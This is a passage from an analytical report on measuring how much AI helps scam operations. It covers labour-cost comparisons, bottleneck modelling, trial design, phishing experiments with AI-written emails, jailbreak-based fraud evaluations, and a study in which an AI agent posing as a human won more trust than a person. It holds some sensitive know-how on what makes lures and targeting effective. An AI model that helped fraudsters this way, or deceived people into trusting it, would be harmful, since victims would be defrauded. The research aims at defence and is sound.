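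In the two middle columns, the AI's conversations cost about a third as much as the worker's, but the AI is cheaper per hand-off in only one of them. If the AI succeeds half as often as the worker, even a free model saves only 8%, because people still have to supervise twice as many conversations for each hand-off. If targets prepared by AI are less likely to pay, the comparison should use cost per payer instead of cost per hand-off.

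The insiders' claim is plausible but poorly documented. Gressel and colleagues give no cost figures and don't say how many insiders made it. Low-level workers are unlikely to have seen a bill for model access. The claim is also about replacing workers. These groups had already given workers a chatbot, which is a different decision.

Calculating the cost of a worker's reply makes the claim more precise. If the $800 worker keeps 20 conversations going and sends 30 replies a day in each, that is 18,000 replies a month at about 4.4 cents each. AI that cost more than this per reply, including supervision, would save money only if it was also more successful. The threshold is lower for existing compounds, because they have already paid recruiters for their workers and can't recover that money by switching to software. If $300 of the $800 is a share of that purchase price, the relevant cost is $500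 a month, or about 2.8 cents a reply, until the group needs to buy more people. A new group could avoid that purchase, so it might choose AI sooner than an existing one.

### How quickly the comparison could change

Suppose AI costs ten times as much as a worker for each hand-off, and assume that its price falls 13-fold a year. The two costs would then be equal after

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 13} \approx 0.9 \text{ years}$$

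or about eleven months. If the ratio had been ten in January 2025, when the interviews about AI were under way, parity would have arrived before the end of that year, and the insiders' claim would now be out of date.

But even if the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls this quickly, the cost of a hand-off may not, because supervision, accounts, identity documents and the staff who maintain the software don't become cheaper with the model. If a worker's hand-off costs $100 and the AI's costs $1,000, of which $50 is supervision, the other $950 has to fall 19-fold for the AI to match the worker, which takes about 14 months. If supervision alone costs $100, a cheaper model can't bring the AI's cost down to the worker's.

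A benchmark question is also very different from a conversation that lasts for weeks. The model must process some record of earlier messages each time it replies, so later replies can cost more than early ones. A cheap model that matches an older one on a science test may be worse at keeping a false identity consistent, or more likely to refuse. Prices also fall at widely different rates for different tasks. If the cost of a usable scam conversation fell only threefold a year, parity would take 25 months.

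Groups' behaviour since then is consistent with a slower change. Gressel and colleagues saw more automation of first contact and early trust building over the last year of their study, but the tools Huber demonstrated in August 2026 still helped workers rather than replacing them. Model fees may not have been the main obstacle, or groups may be slow to reorganise work that is already profitable.

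### How the limit moves

When a group eases the limit at one stage, another stage usually becomes the limit. The table shows the invented operation after a better lure has doubled its qualified replies to 400 a month. At each step, the group eases only the current limit. Its launderers can initially move $300,000 a month.

| Step | Payers | Loss | Limiting stage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: room for 200 conversations | 10 | $200,000 | Trust building |
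| AI makes room for 400 conversations | 12.5 | $250,000 | Conversion |
| The group hires closers and can take 60 cases | 15 | $300,000 | Cash-out |
| New launderers can move $500,000 | 20 | $400,000 | Lure, targeting and trust building together |

The AI tool adds $50,000 a month at first. The two later steps add another $150,000 a month, but they would have added nothing without the extra conversations. An estimate made in the first month would therefore miss most of the eventual harm, while an analyst making one a year later would have to decide how much of the increase to attribute to the AI, the closers and the launderers.

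The group can relieve some limits faster than others. Software can add conversation capacity within days, while finding a skilled closer or a trustworthy launderer may take months. The analyst should therefore report the uplift for a stated period and list the stages that the group could expand within it. Eventually the supply of people who can be deceived becomes the limit. In Herley's model, as likely payers become rarer, the number of victims falls even faster, because the group can profitably pursue only a shrinking share of those payers. In one example, likely payers become ten times rarer and the number of victims falls almost 24-fold.

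The risk of raids makes workers more expensive. Suppose a compound with 260 junior workers has a 2% chance each month of a raid that would cost it $2 million in lost workers, equipment and income. The expected cost is $40,000 a month, or about $154 per worker, which raises the cost of an $800 worker by 19%. The price at which AI becomes competitive then rises from 4.4 to 5.3 cents a reply. The increase would be smaller if raids also threatened the AI version, since only the difference in risk affects the choice.

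Gressel and colleagues expect pressure on compounds to push groups towards automation, because software needs no dormitories and can run from anywhere. This is a prediction, and they have no measurements of labour costs before and after raids. Labour costs could even fall for a while at compounds that escape the raids, if threatened operators sell them workers cheaply. A raid may also remove closers and managers, whom AI doesn't yet replace. The group could then hold plenty of conversations at low cost but would have nobody to finish them, so conversion would be the limiting stage until it found new closers.

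## Designing a test of AI's effect at one stage

Insiders' accounts give almost none of the pass rates and capacities used in the model of the whole operation, so researchers have to estimate them with tests. They can choose from four designs, which measure different things.

| Design | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a model's answers | How usable a model's help is | Whether people would use the help, and how well they would do without it |
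| Randomised trial of people with and without AI | The effect of assistance | What AI could do with nobody involved |
| Direct contest between AI and people | The effect of substitution | How people do when they work with AI |
| Simulated target | How a person or an AI performs against software that plays the target | Whether real people would react in the same way |

The right design for a stage depends on its entry in the AI column of the stage map. For the 300-person organisation, trust building is marked "assistance", so a randomised trial suits it best. First contact could involve either assistance or a chatbot, so it would need both a randomised trial and a contest. Scoring answers is much quicker than either design and can help decide which uses of AI are worth a trial.

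### Scoring a model's answers

Mai and colleagues used the scoring design in a fraud evaluation published in February 2026. They wrote three scenarios, each in versions for three types of criminal, and each version had an opening question and a follow-up for each of six stages. They put these questions to 14 models in various settings, which produced 20,088 evaluations.

A language model, GPT-4.1, graded each answer on two six-point scales. *Actionability* measures how ready the material is to use, and *information access* measures how much the answer adds to an ordinary web search. On the actionability scale, level 2 is general information, level 3 is a draft that needs more work, and level 4 is ready to use.

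| Share of answers | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or below, all models | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Level 4 or above, all models | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Level 4 or above, models with safety training removed | 22.5% | 10.7% |

Removing safety training appears to affect what a model will write more than what it has learned. Among models with safety training removed, the share of high grades was four times the overall figure for actionability, but only 1.4 times for information access. Models' answers were also more usable, on average, when a request sounded harmless.

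The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, concludes that current text models provide "limited operational uplift for fraud". The grades suggest that most models of the time gave little ready-made help, but they don't measure uplift because no people took part.

Mai and colleagues fixed the questions in advance, which made the models easy to compare. A real criminal could rephrase a question after a refusal or ask for corrections, and might get more help than the grades suggest. But police and policy experts helped refine the questions, and a beginner might get less help because they might not know what to ask.

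The grades are also hard to use for a single stage, because a late-stage grade can depend on what happened at earlier stages. Each question came after the earlier ones in the same conversation, and in one run a model refused to answer because the conversation so far looked malicious. The researchers' statistical model compares AI models, types of fraud and types of criminal, but has no term for the stage, so it doesn't estimate where in a scam the AI models helped most.

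Automated grading adds some error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1's agreement with human experts on actionability was 0.72, compared with 0.85 among the experts themselves. Small errors matter when high grades are rare. If GPT-4.1 recognised every ready-to-use answer but also gave high grades to 3% of the others, the true share of ready-to-use answers would be about 2.7%, not the measured 5.6%. Having people regrade a sample of the high-scoring answers would show how many were overrated.

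The test also covered only text, but scam workers routinely change their faces in video calls. Neither grade measures time, so AI could get a low actionability grade and still greatly increase an operation's capacity by speeding up translation and drafting.

### Trials of people with and without AI

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of AI's effect on people's performance. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials and six concerned biology, the most common subject.

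One large biology trial is a useful model for fraud researchers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks in summer 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they made was harmless.

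The control group, which works without AI, should have the baseline tools. For the 300-person organisation, these are translation software and scripts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI. If the AI group had everything in one window while the control group switched between three programs, the trial would count the benefit of the single window as an effect of AI.

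*Cyborg evals* cites a survey in which 30% to 50% of software developers said they had kept some tasks out of a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the study will underestimate its effect. *Cyborg evals* proposes instead comparing people who use current AI with people who use the next generation. That comparison suits a release decision, but it doesn't answer the question about the 300-person organisation.

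**Contamination.** Some people in the control group may use AI secretly. Earlier estimates cited in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) put the share of online survey respondents who use language models at 5% to 35%. Let *c* be the share of the control group that uses AI, and *n* the share of the AI group that ignores it. If AI helps everyone who uses it equally, then:

$$\text{observed effect} = (1 - c - n) \times \text{true effect}$$

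With *c* at 35% and *n* at zero, the measured effect would be only 65% of the true effect, and the trial would need about 2.4 times as many participants to detect it. Hong and colleagues gave the control group laptops that blocked AI tools, and only four of its 76 members reported using AI for help.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends logging what people use but comparing them by the group they were assigned to. Dropping those who broke the rules could leave one group with more diligent people than the other. The choice made a difference in the biology trial. In the cell-growing task, the AI group's advantage had a *p*-value of 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among those with good attendance. (A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect.)

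**Incentives.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests paying participants an hourly wage that matches their skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones, because real offenders are often highly motivated. Bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat, which makes monitoring more important. No trial can ethically reproduce the threats that coerced workers face, and the effect of those threats on workers' use of AI is unknown.

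AI company staff are convenient participants, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that they may be more technically sophisticated than many criminals. Researchers can measure participants' experience and then randomise within each skill level, so that experts are split evenly between the group with AI and the group without.

Participants' experience with AI can also affect the result. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of AI training before assigning the groups, so that the groups would differ only in their access to AI. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Scam workers use chatbots every day, and some share instructions that have worked well. A trial with newly trained volunteers could therefore underestimate how much AI helps scam workers.

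Keeping the model fixed throughout a trial makes the result clearer, but the result describes an older model by the time it appears. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out in the last weeks of the trial, so their result is an average over a changing set of models. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems and took part in the trial, counted four new frontier models launched while it ran. METR says companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks.

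### How many people a trial needs

*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. For a yes-or-no result, such as whether a target replies, the approximate number needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> are the rates without and with AI. The two *z* values depend on the significance threshold and the power, which is 80% in the table. The usual threshold for a significant result is a *p*-value below 0.05, but *Principles and Guidelines* recommends 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because early results can set precedents.

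| Rate without AI → with AI | Needed per group at 0.05 | Needed per group at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% → 4% | about 1,140 | about 1,930 |
| 20% → 40% | about 80 | about 130 |

Both rows describe a doubling, but the rarer outcome needs over 14 times as many participants. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total, too few for either row. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that testing whether AI helps one kind of person more than another takes about four times as many participants as testing its overall effect.

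In a fraud trial, one worker may write to many targets, whose responses all depend partly on that worker's skill. The trial then needs more targets than it would if the responses were independent, by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of targets per worker and *ρ* is the correlation between responses to the same worker. With 100 targets per worker and a correlation of only 0.02, it needs about three times as many targets. Recruiting more workers, with fewer targets each, reduces this factor.

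*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that such trials should aim for detailed description instead of statistical power, because people and conditions vary too much. In its pilot of ten volunteers, three of the five with AI completed the experiment on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. That difference could easily be chance, but watching the volunteers also revealed that an early version of the AI system often told people to press red buttons that did not exist. In a fraud trial, researchers could watch how often workers edit the AI's drafts, which would help to distinguish assistance from near-substitution. But a study this small can't supply a pass rate for the model of the whole operation.

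### Why single tasks and the full sequence can give different results

Hong and colleagues' main outcome, chosen before the trial began, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table shows this result and the results for each task. The percentages for tasks other than growing cells are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

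| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main outcome. None of these differences was statistically significant.

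Even with perfect data, it would be wrong to multiply the three core task ratios and predict that AI would raise completion of the sequence 1.6 times, because the task rates are not conditional on the earlier tasks. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the virus ratio already includes some of AI's effect on growing cells.

Some people also succeeded at one task but failed at another. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four completed all three core tasks. In the internet group, nine produced the virus, 14 assembled the DNA and five completed all three. Helping more people succeed at one task doesn't increase the number who complete the full sequence if those additional people fail at a different task.

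Chance could also explain the gap, since only nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and the predicted 1.6. The trial also had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that AI fails to help with the full sequence.

The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The Los Alamos pilot's report recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, to leave room for improvement, but the biology trial shows that researchers learn little if almost nobody succeeds with AI either. Larger pilots would help researchers find tasks of suitable difficulty.

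Recording partial progress also helps, although getting further is not the same as finishing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. In a fraud experiment, researchers could record whether a target replied, was still talking after a week or agreed to a harmless request.

The Los Alamos report also recommends letting everyone attempt each part of a task, even after failing an earlier one. A fraud researcher could do this by giving every worker a similar set of targets at the start of trust building. This allows the researcher to estimate the effect at that stage separately and avoids running out of cases. But it removes the effect of earlier stages on which targets reach trust building, so the test would not detect a lure that attracts less promising people. To detect that,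 the researcher could also carry some cases forward from one stage to the next and compare the results.

### Contests and simulated targets

A test should compare AI with the kind of worker it would replace, giving both the same task and the same information. It should also record how much time people spend supervising the AI, because the cost per hand-off has to include that time.

A shortage of available human partners can undermine random assignment. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI advisers in an online experiment. Participants assigned to a human adviser were moved to the AI group if no partner appeared within three minutes, and 66 of the 141 people in the AI group had been moved this way. They may have taken part at quieter times of day or differed from the others in other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by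 assigning participants only once a human partner is available. They can also have each participant talk to both a person and an AI, as Gressel and colleagues did in their seven-day conversation experiment.

Software that plays the target allows thousands of conversations without risk to anyone, but researchers need evidence that it behaves like real people. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) shows how to check this in another field. It tested AI interviewers on simulated interviewees, then compared the results with those from 15 studies of 450 real people, using the same five interviewers and three topics. The simulation's design was final before the comparison, so it could not be adjusted to match the human results.

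A fraud researcher could run the same check with consenting volunteers and a harmless request. Even a simulation that passed this check would be weak evidence about conversion, because neither simulated targets nor volunteers risk their savings. Simulations are more useful for comparing a new model with last year's or for choosing which differences to test on people.

### Ethical limits

A fraud experiment can become unrealistic if participants know exactly what it tests. Gressel and colleagues used authorised deception. Volunteers agreed to join a study of how people form relationships online, and learned only at the end that one of their partners had been an AI. An ethics board should review any such plan in advance. Researchers should also let people leave at any time, and screen out anyone a false friendship could seriously hurt, such as recent fraud victims.

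These protections limit what a trial can measure. Volunteers may trust a partner in a study more than a stranger who texts them. Researchers also can't take anyone's savings, so they replace the final payment with a harmless request. A trial can therefore estimate how AI changes people's willingness to comply, but it can't directly estimate how much money they would lose.

Publication needs care because a detailed account of what worked could help criminals. Mai and colleagues share their questions and detailed grading rules only with verified researchers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving sensitive details to an independent body and publishing that body's statement alongside the results.

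### A checklist for judging a stage study

A reader can first try to state the result in one sentence, using a template from *Principles and Guidelines*. For the biology trial, the sentence would be "Among novices, access to AI changed the share who completed the core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9) over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone." If a study doesn't give enough information to complete such a sentence, its conclusion is probably too broad. The table lists further checks.

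| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Does the design match AI's role at the stage? | A contest between AI and people used to estimate assistance |
| Does the control group have the baseline tools? | People with no tools standing in for workers with scripts and translation software |
| Who took part? | Staff of an AI company standing in for newly trained scam workers |
| Who used AI in practice? | No record of use in either group |
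| Which model did people use, and with what safeguards? | "A leading chatbot", with no version or date |
| Did the researchers choose the main outcome in advance? | A headline based on the one task that improved |
| Could the study have detected a realistic effect? | "No effect" reported from a few dozen people |
| Did the people or software grading the results know who had AI? | Automated grades with no human check |
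| Is the pass rate conditional on the previous stage? | Shares of all participants multiplied together |
| Does the study measure time as well as success? | Better messages reported as higher capacity |
| Did an ethics board approve any deception, and did participants learn the truth afterwards? | Messages to members of the public who never agreed to take part |
| Could the harm to participants have been smaller? | Real payments or sensitive personal data where a harmless request would have worked |

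## Measuring the effect on lures and targeting

AI can improve the start of a fraud by writing messages that more people answer, by making messages cheaper to produce, or by helping a group choose whom to contact. These correspond to the efficacy, volume and target uplift in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. A test has to separate these effects, because a group that writes better messages and also picks better recipients will get more replies for both reasons.

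| Effect | Quantity to measure | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Better messages | Share of recipients who respond | The recipients and the means of delivery |
| Cheaper messages | Cost per delivered message, including accounts and checking | The response rate |
| Better choice of recipients | Expected loss per person contacted | The message and the number of people contacted |

Most of the experiments concern phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message meant to get the recipient to click a link, often to steal a password. In spear phishing, the fraudster tailors the message to each recipient.

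### The largest trial of personalised messages

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to staff at a German university as part of its security training. They started with 7,741 email addresses and found public information online for 4,010 of them. Small open models (versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Phi) used that information to write a different email to each of 3,310 people. A security researcher wrote personal emails to another 100, and everyone else received one of two generic emails.

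| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides those clicks by emails sent. The table uses emails delivered throughout.)

The researchers conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but the comparison behind this figure mixes the effect of personalisation with a difference between two groups of people. Staff with no public information about them received only generic emails, and they clicked on those less often than their colleagues did. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

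| Public information about the recipient | Clicked, personalised by AI | Clicked, generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |
| All three groups | 10.4% | 5.9% | 1.8 |

The overall ratio is 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.5. The ratios for the separate groups are less certain because each generic figure is based on only 10 or 12 clicks.

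Even 1.8 may not be the effect of personal details alone, because the emails also differed in topic. The generic ones asked people to reset a password or fill in a survey, while the personalised ones mostly offered things like conference invitations and research collaborations. Topic can greatly affect how many people click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing simulations, describes an experiment on 7,225 students in which 37.3% clicked on a threat about course registration, compared with an average of 13.3% across all the emails.

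Surprisingly, AI did worst with the targets it had the most information about. Czybik and colleagues found that models given a lot of material paraphrased more and strayed from the facts in the profile, which made the emails less specific. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, found something similar in emails based on Instagram posts. The emails usually included only one or two real details about the target, and the model made up most of the other names and places.

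*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) found that extra detail did help. In the study, 180 American workers saw simulated phishing emails with four levels of personal detail. The odds that someone said they would click rose by 28% per level, and so about doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But the workers had typed in their own job, colleague and project, so the model started with accurate facts. When it added something wrong or vague, people became suspicious. The participants also knew that every email was fake, and what people say they would do is weaker evidence than a click. Together, the studies suggest that using a few facts accurately matters more than how much data a group collects.

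### Earlier trials against human experts

Researchers have run a series of smaller trials since 2023. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, in which the researchers sent emails to 112 volunteers. Between 30% and 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules about persuasion.

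A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 101 volunteers recruited around universities (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). The click rate was 12% for a generic email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

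Each group had only about 25 people, so these results don't establish that AI had caught up with experts. The data are compatible with a gap of almost 30 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), discloses a formatting error in the links of 11 of the 24 expert emails. Those 11 had a click rate of 72%, which means the other 13 had a rate of about 38%.

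The generic email is a doubtful baseline too. It began as real spam, and the researchers rewrote it until email filters let it through. Filters might have blocked the original spam, so the trial could understate the gap between ordinary spam and AI emails in practice.

In the German trial, where a person tailored every email, recipients clicked on the human's emails more than twice as often as on the AI's. The models in that trial were much weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was itself over two years old by late 2026. Neither trial shows how a current model compares with a person who researches each target.

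Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, studied 108 older volunteers from two groups in California. Each received one to three AI-written emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked. That is 4.5% of the 268 emails, which is the rate to use when estimating clicks from a number of messages. Eight of the clicks came from 91 emails by Meta's models, three from 83 by Grok and one from 22 by Claude, while 40 emails by DeepSeek and 33 by GPT drew none. The models can't be ranked from so few clicks and several different email templates. Nobody received a human-written email, so the study doesn't measure uplift.

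### Why a click is not a loss

Someone who clicks may close the page or notice the fraud before typing a password. Some studies record what people do after clicking. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), which covered about 9,000 university employees over 11 months, logged whether people opened an email, clicked the link and entered their login details. An analyst can use such records to calculate a separate pass rate for each step.

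Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many phishing clicks lead to a payment, so they used figures from ordinary online marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. At American wages and with the same click rate, the estimated result of fully automated phishing goes from a loss of $11 an hour at the low end of that range to a profit of $310 an hour at the high end.

The gap is even wider for romance-baiting, because the target has to reply to a stranger and then keep talking for weeks. A message that gets a quick click may be poor at starting a conversation.

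Response rates from volunteers don't carry over directly either, and can be too high or too low. The volunteers in the 2024 trial had told the researchers their university and field and expected marketing emails based on that information, so they may have clicked more readily than strangers would. But only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, which suggests that some never saw the email. The older volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, and the German staff received a warning about phishing a week before the trial started, so both groups were probably more careful than usual. For comparison, employees in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) clicked on 5.67% of 117,864 simulated emails.

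It is safer to take the starting rate from the operation itself and only the ratio from a trial. But a ratio can give impossible results when the starting rate is high. The 2024 trial's ratio of AI to generic emails is about 4.7, and applying it to a lure that 30% of people already answer would give a response rate of 141%.

### What cheaper messages are worth

Czybik and colleagues put the cost of an AI-personalised email at about 3 cents. Their human writer had seven minutes per email, which would cost about 31 cents if a scam worker costs $800 a month for 300 hours (invented figures). At the trial's click rates, each click would cost about 29 cents with AI and $1.28 with the human writer.

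Which measure matters depends on the group's limiting resource. A group with millions of addresses would therefore choose AI, but one with a short list of wealthy people might not, because it would lose more than half its clicks to save about 28 cents per email.

The saving also depends on how thoroughly people did the work before. Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes to research and write to one person by hand, almost five times as long as the German trial allowed, although they timed only four cases. When a person checked the AI's emails, even one that needed no changes took about a minute. At the invented wage, that minute costs 4.4 cents, slightly more than the AI's 4 cents. Assistance would then cost about twice as much as substitution, for a click rate of 56% instead of 54%.

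These figures leave out the cost of delivery, such as replacing accounts that a platform has closed.

### Measuring the choice of recipients

The phishing trials say little about targeting, because the researchers decided who would receive an email. One suitable measure is precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{people contacted who would pay if pursued}}{\text{all people contacted}}$$

Nobody can observe the top line for people the group never pursues. Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting volunteers who confidentially report their savings and investing experience. Workers with and without AI would see only each volunteer's public information and pick the 20 most promising out of 100. The share of correct picks would measure targeting without deceiving the volunteers. However, it would measure how well workers identify people who have money, which may differ from how well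 they identify people who would hand it over.

The AI tool in the 2024 trial produced a good profile in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%, but even an accurate profile may belong to someone who would never pay. The volunteers had also supplied details that made them easy to find. In the German trial, a search found nothing for almost half the staff, and a search on a stranger's phone number may find even less.

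Precision also doesn't measure how much each victim loses. In the following invented example, a group contacts 100,000 people a month, either at random or from a list that AI has filtered for signs of wealth. Wealthier people reply less often, but more of them are worth pursuing.

| Monthly result | Random list | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Worth pursuing | 200 | 180 |
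| Reach hand-off | 20 | 21.6 |
| Pay | 10 | 10.8 |
| Average loss | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| Total loss | $200,000 | $280,800 |
| Expected loss per person contacted | $2.00 | $2.81 |

Replies fall by 40% while the group's income rises by 40%. An evaluator who counted only replies would conclude that AI had made the lure worse. Precision rises by only 8%, because most of the gain comes from larger losses per victim. The expected loss per person contacted captures both changes.

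Whether the filter is worth using depends on the cost per profile. Suppose the group must profile 500,000 people to find its 100,000. At 4 cents each, the profiles cost $20,000, well below the extra $80,800. Heiding and colleagues took 23 minutes to research each person by hand, which at the invented wage would cost about $1.04 per person, or over $500,000 in total. In this example, AI makes an unprofitable filter profitable, even if it chooses no better than a person would. A group that profiles only the people who reply would spend far less with or without AI, so AI would save it less.

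### Reach into new languages

Language reach is the number of extra people a group can contact effectively because it can write to them in their own language. An analyst can estimate it for each language by multiplying the number of contacts by the difference in reply rates with and without AI. Suppose a group sends 50,000 messages in Spanish. If 1% of recipients reply when the group uses ordinary translation software and 1.6% reply when it uses a language model, the gain is 300 replies. An analyst who assumed the group could not write Spanish without the model would count all 800 replies as the gain.

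If the group could not write in the language before, the baseline is zero and a ratio is meaningless, so the result has to be an absolute number. The group also needs workers who can handle the extra replies in that language. If it can translate text but has no closer who can speak to the target on the phone, it may gain many conversations but few payments.

Direct measurements are scarce. OpenAI describes Cambodian scammers asking ChatGPT for replies in "American English", which suggests they wanted to sound native but doesn't show whether more people answered. Heiding and Lermen tested only English. A useful trial would compare how native speakers respond to opening messages from a language model and from older translation software. It would report the results separately for each language, since the translation software is probably much better in some languages than in others.

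### Does distribution matter more than the message?

In its February 2026 review of the scams and influence campaigns it had disrupted, OpenAI concluded that AI-written content did not appear to be decisive on its own. Some AI-written social media posts from influence campaigns received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and the popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to explain more of the difference. For scams, OpenAI similarly considered the method of distribution, such as the targeted advertisements in the "Date Bait" case, a significant factor in success, however much the group used AI.

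This finding is compatible with a trial by Czybik and colleagues in which AI personalisation raised clicks by 80%, because the two measure different things. The trial had the university's spam filter accept its sender in advance, so nearly every working address received the email. It therefore measured the effect of a better message once it arrives, while OpenAI looked at operations that reached vastly different numbers of people.

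Suppose 1% of the people who see a human-written advertisement respond, and 1.8% respond to an AI-written one. Among 5,000 viewers, AI adds 40 responses. If the group instead pays to show the human-written version to 50,000 similar people, it gets 450 more responses than it would from 5,000. Even though AI raises the response rate as much as it did in the trial, distribution accounts for most of the difference between a small campaign and a large one.

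OpenAI's conclusion is weaker evidence about causes than the trial, because the company had no comparison group and calls its evidence too fragmentary for reliable comparisons between scams. It also sells the models, so it has an interest in finding that they weren't decisive. But the email trials can't refute its conclusion, because they never varied distribution. Researchers could test the effects of AI writing and targeting together by showing human-written and AI-written versions of a harmless advertisement to a broad audience and to a carefully chosen one.

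For the 300-person organisation, the type of lure determines which result to use. A wrong-number text is generic, and in the German trial a generic email written by AI and one written by people had similar click rates. A ratio of 1.0 is a reasonable starting value for such texts in languages the workers already write well, though it rests on only one email of each kind. For openings tailored to each person, 1.3 to 2.5 is a better starting range, which the analyst should widen because clicking a link differs from answering a stranger. Replies in new languages need their own rows. The estimate should use the same advertising spending with and without AI, unless there is evidence that AI changed it.

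## Measuring the effect on trust building and conversion

After a target replies, the group still has to win their trust and get their money. The model of the whole operation needs a pass rate for each step: the share of conversations that reach the hand-off to the closers, and the share of those targets who pay. The evidence on both rates comes from studies that used volunteers, harmless requests and small sums.

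### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues ran the test that most resembles a romance-baiting conversation. They enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Each volunteer texted with two partners, a person and an AI agent, for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI. Ten volunteers withdrew, leaving 22 for the analysis.

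Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. The agent ran on two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, inside software that kept track of earlier chats and replied at a human pace. The result applies to that whole system, so a worker who pastes messages into a chatbot might not get the same effect. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers then rated how much they trusted each partner.

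| Outcome | Result | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Higher for the AI | 0.004 |
| Feeling of connection | Higher for the AI | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Higher for the AI, but not significantly | 0.076 |
| Trust in online conversation | Higher for the AI, but not significantly | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | Higher for the AI | 0.007 |
| Installed the app | 46% for the AI, 18% for the person | Not reported |

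In the last row, the percentages correspond to about ten of the 22 volunteers complying with the AI and four with the person. The researchers call this difference significant, but they report neither a test nor how many people installed both apps. The same people answered both requests, so the significance depends on that overlap. If all four who complied with the person also complied with the AI, an exact McNemar test (which compares paired yes-or-no answers) gives a *p*-value of 0.03. If one or more of the four refused the AI, the *p*-value is between 0.07 and 0.18. The evidence that people trusted the AI more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they complied with it more.

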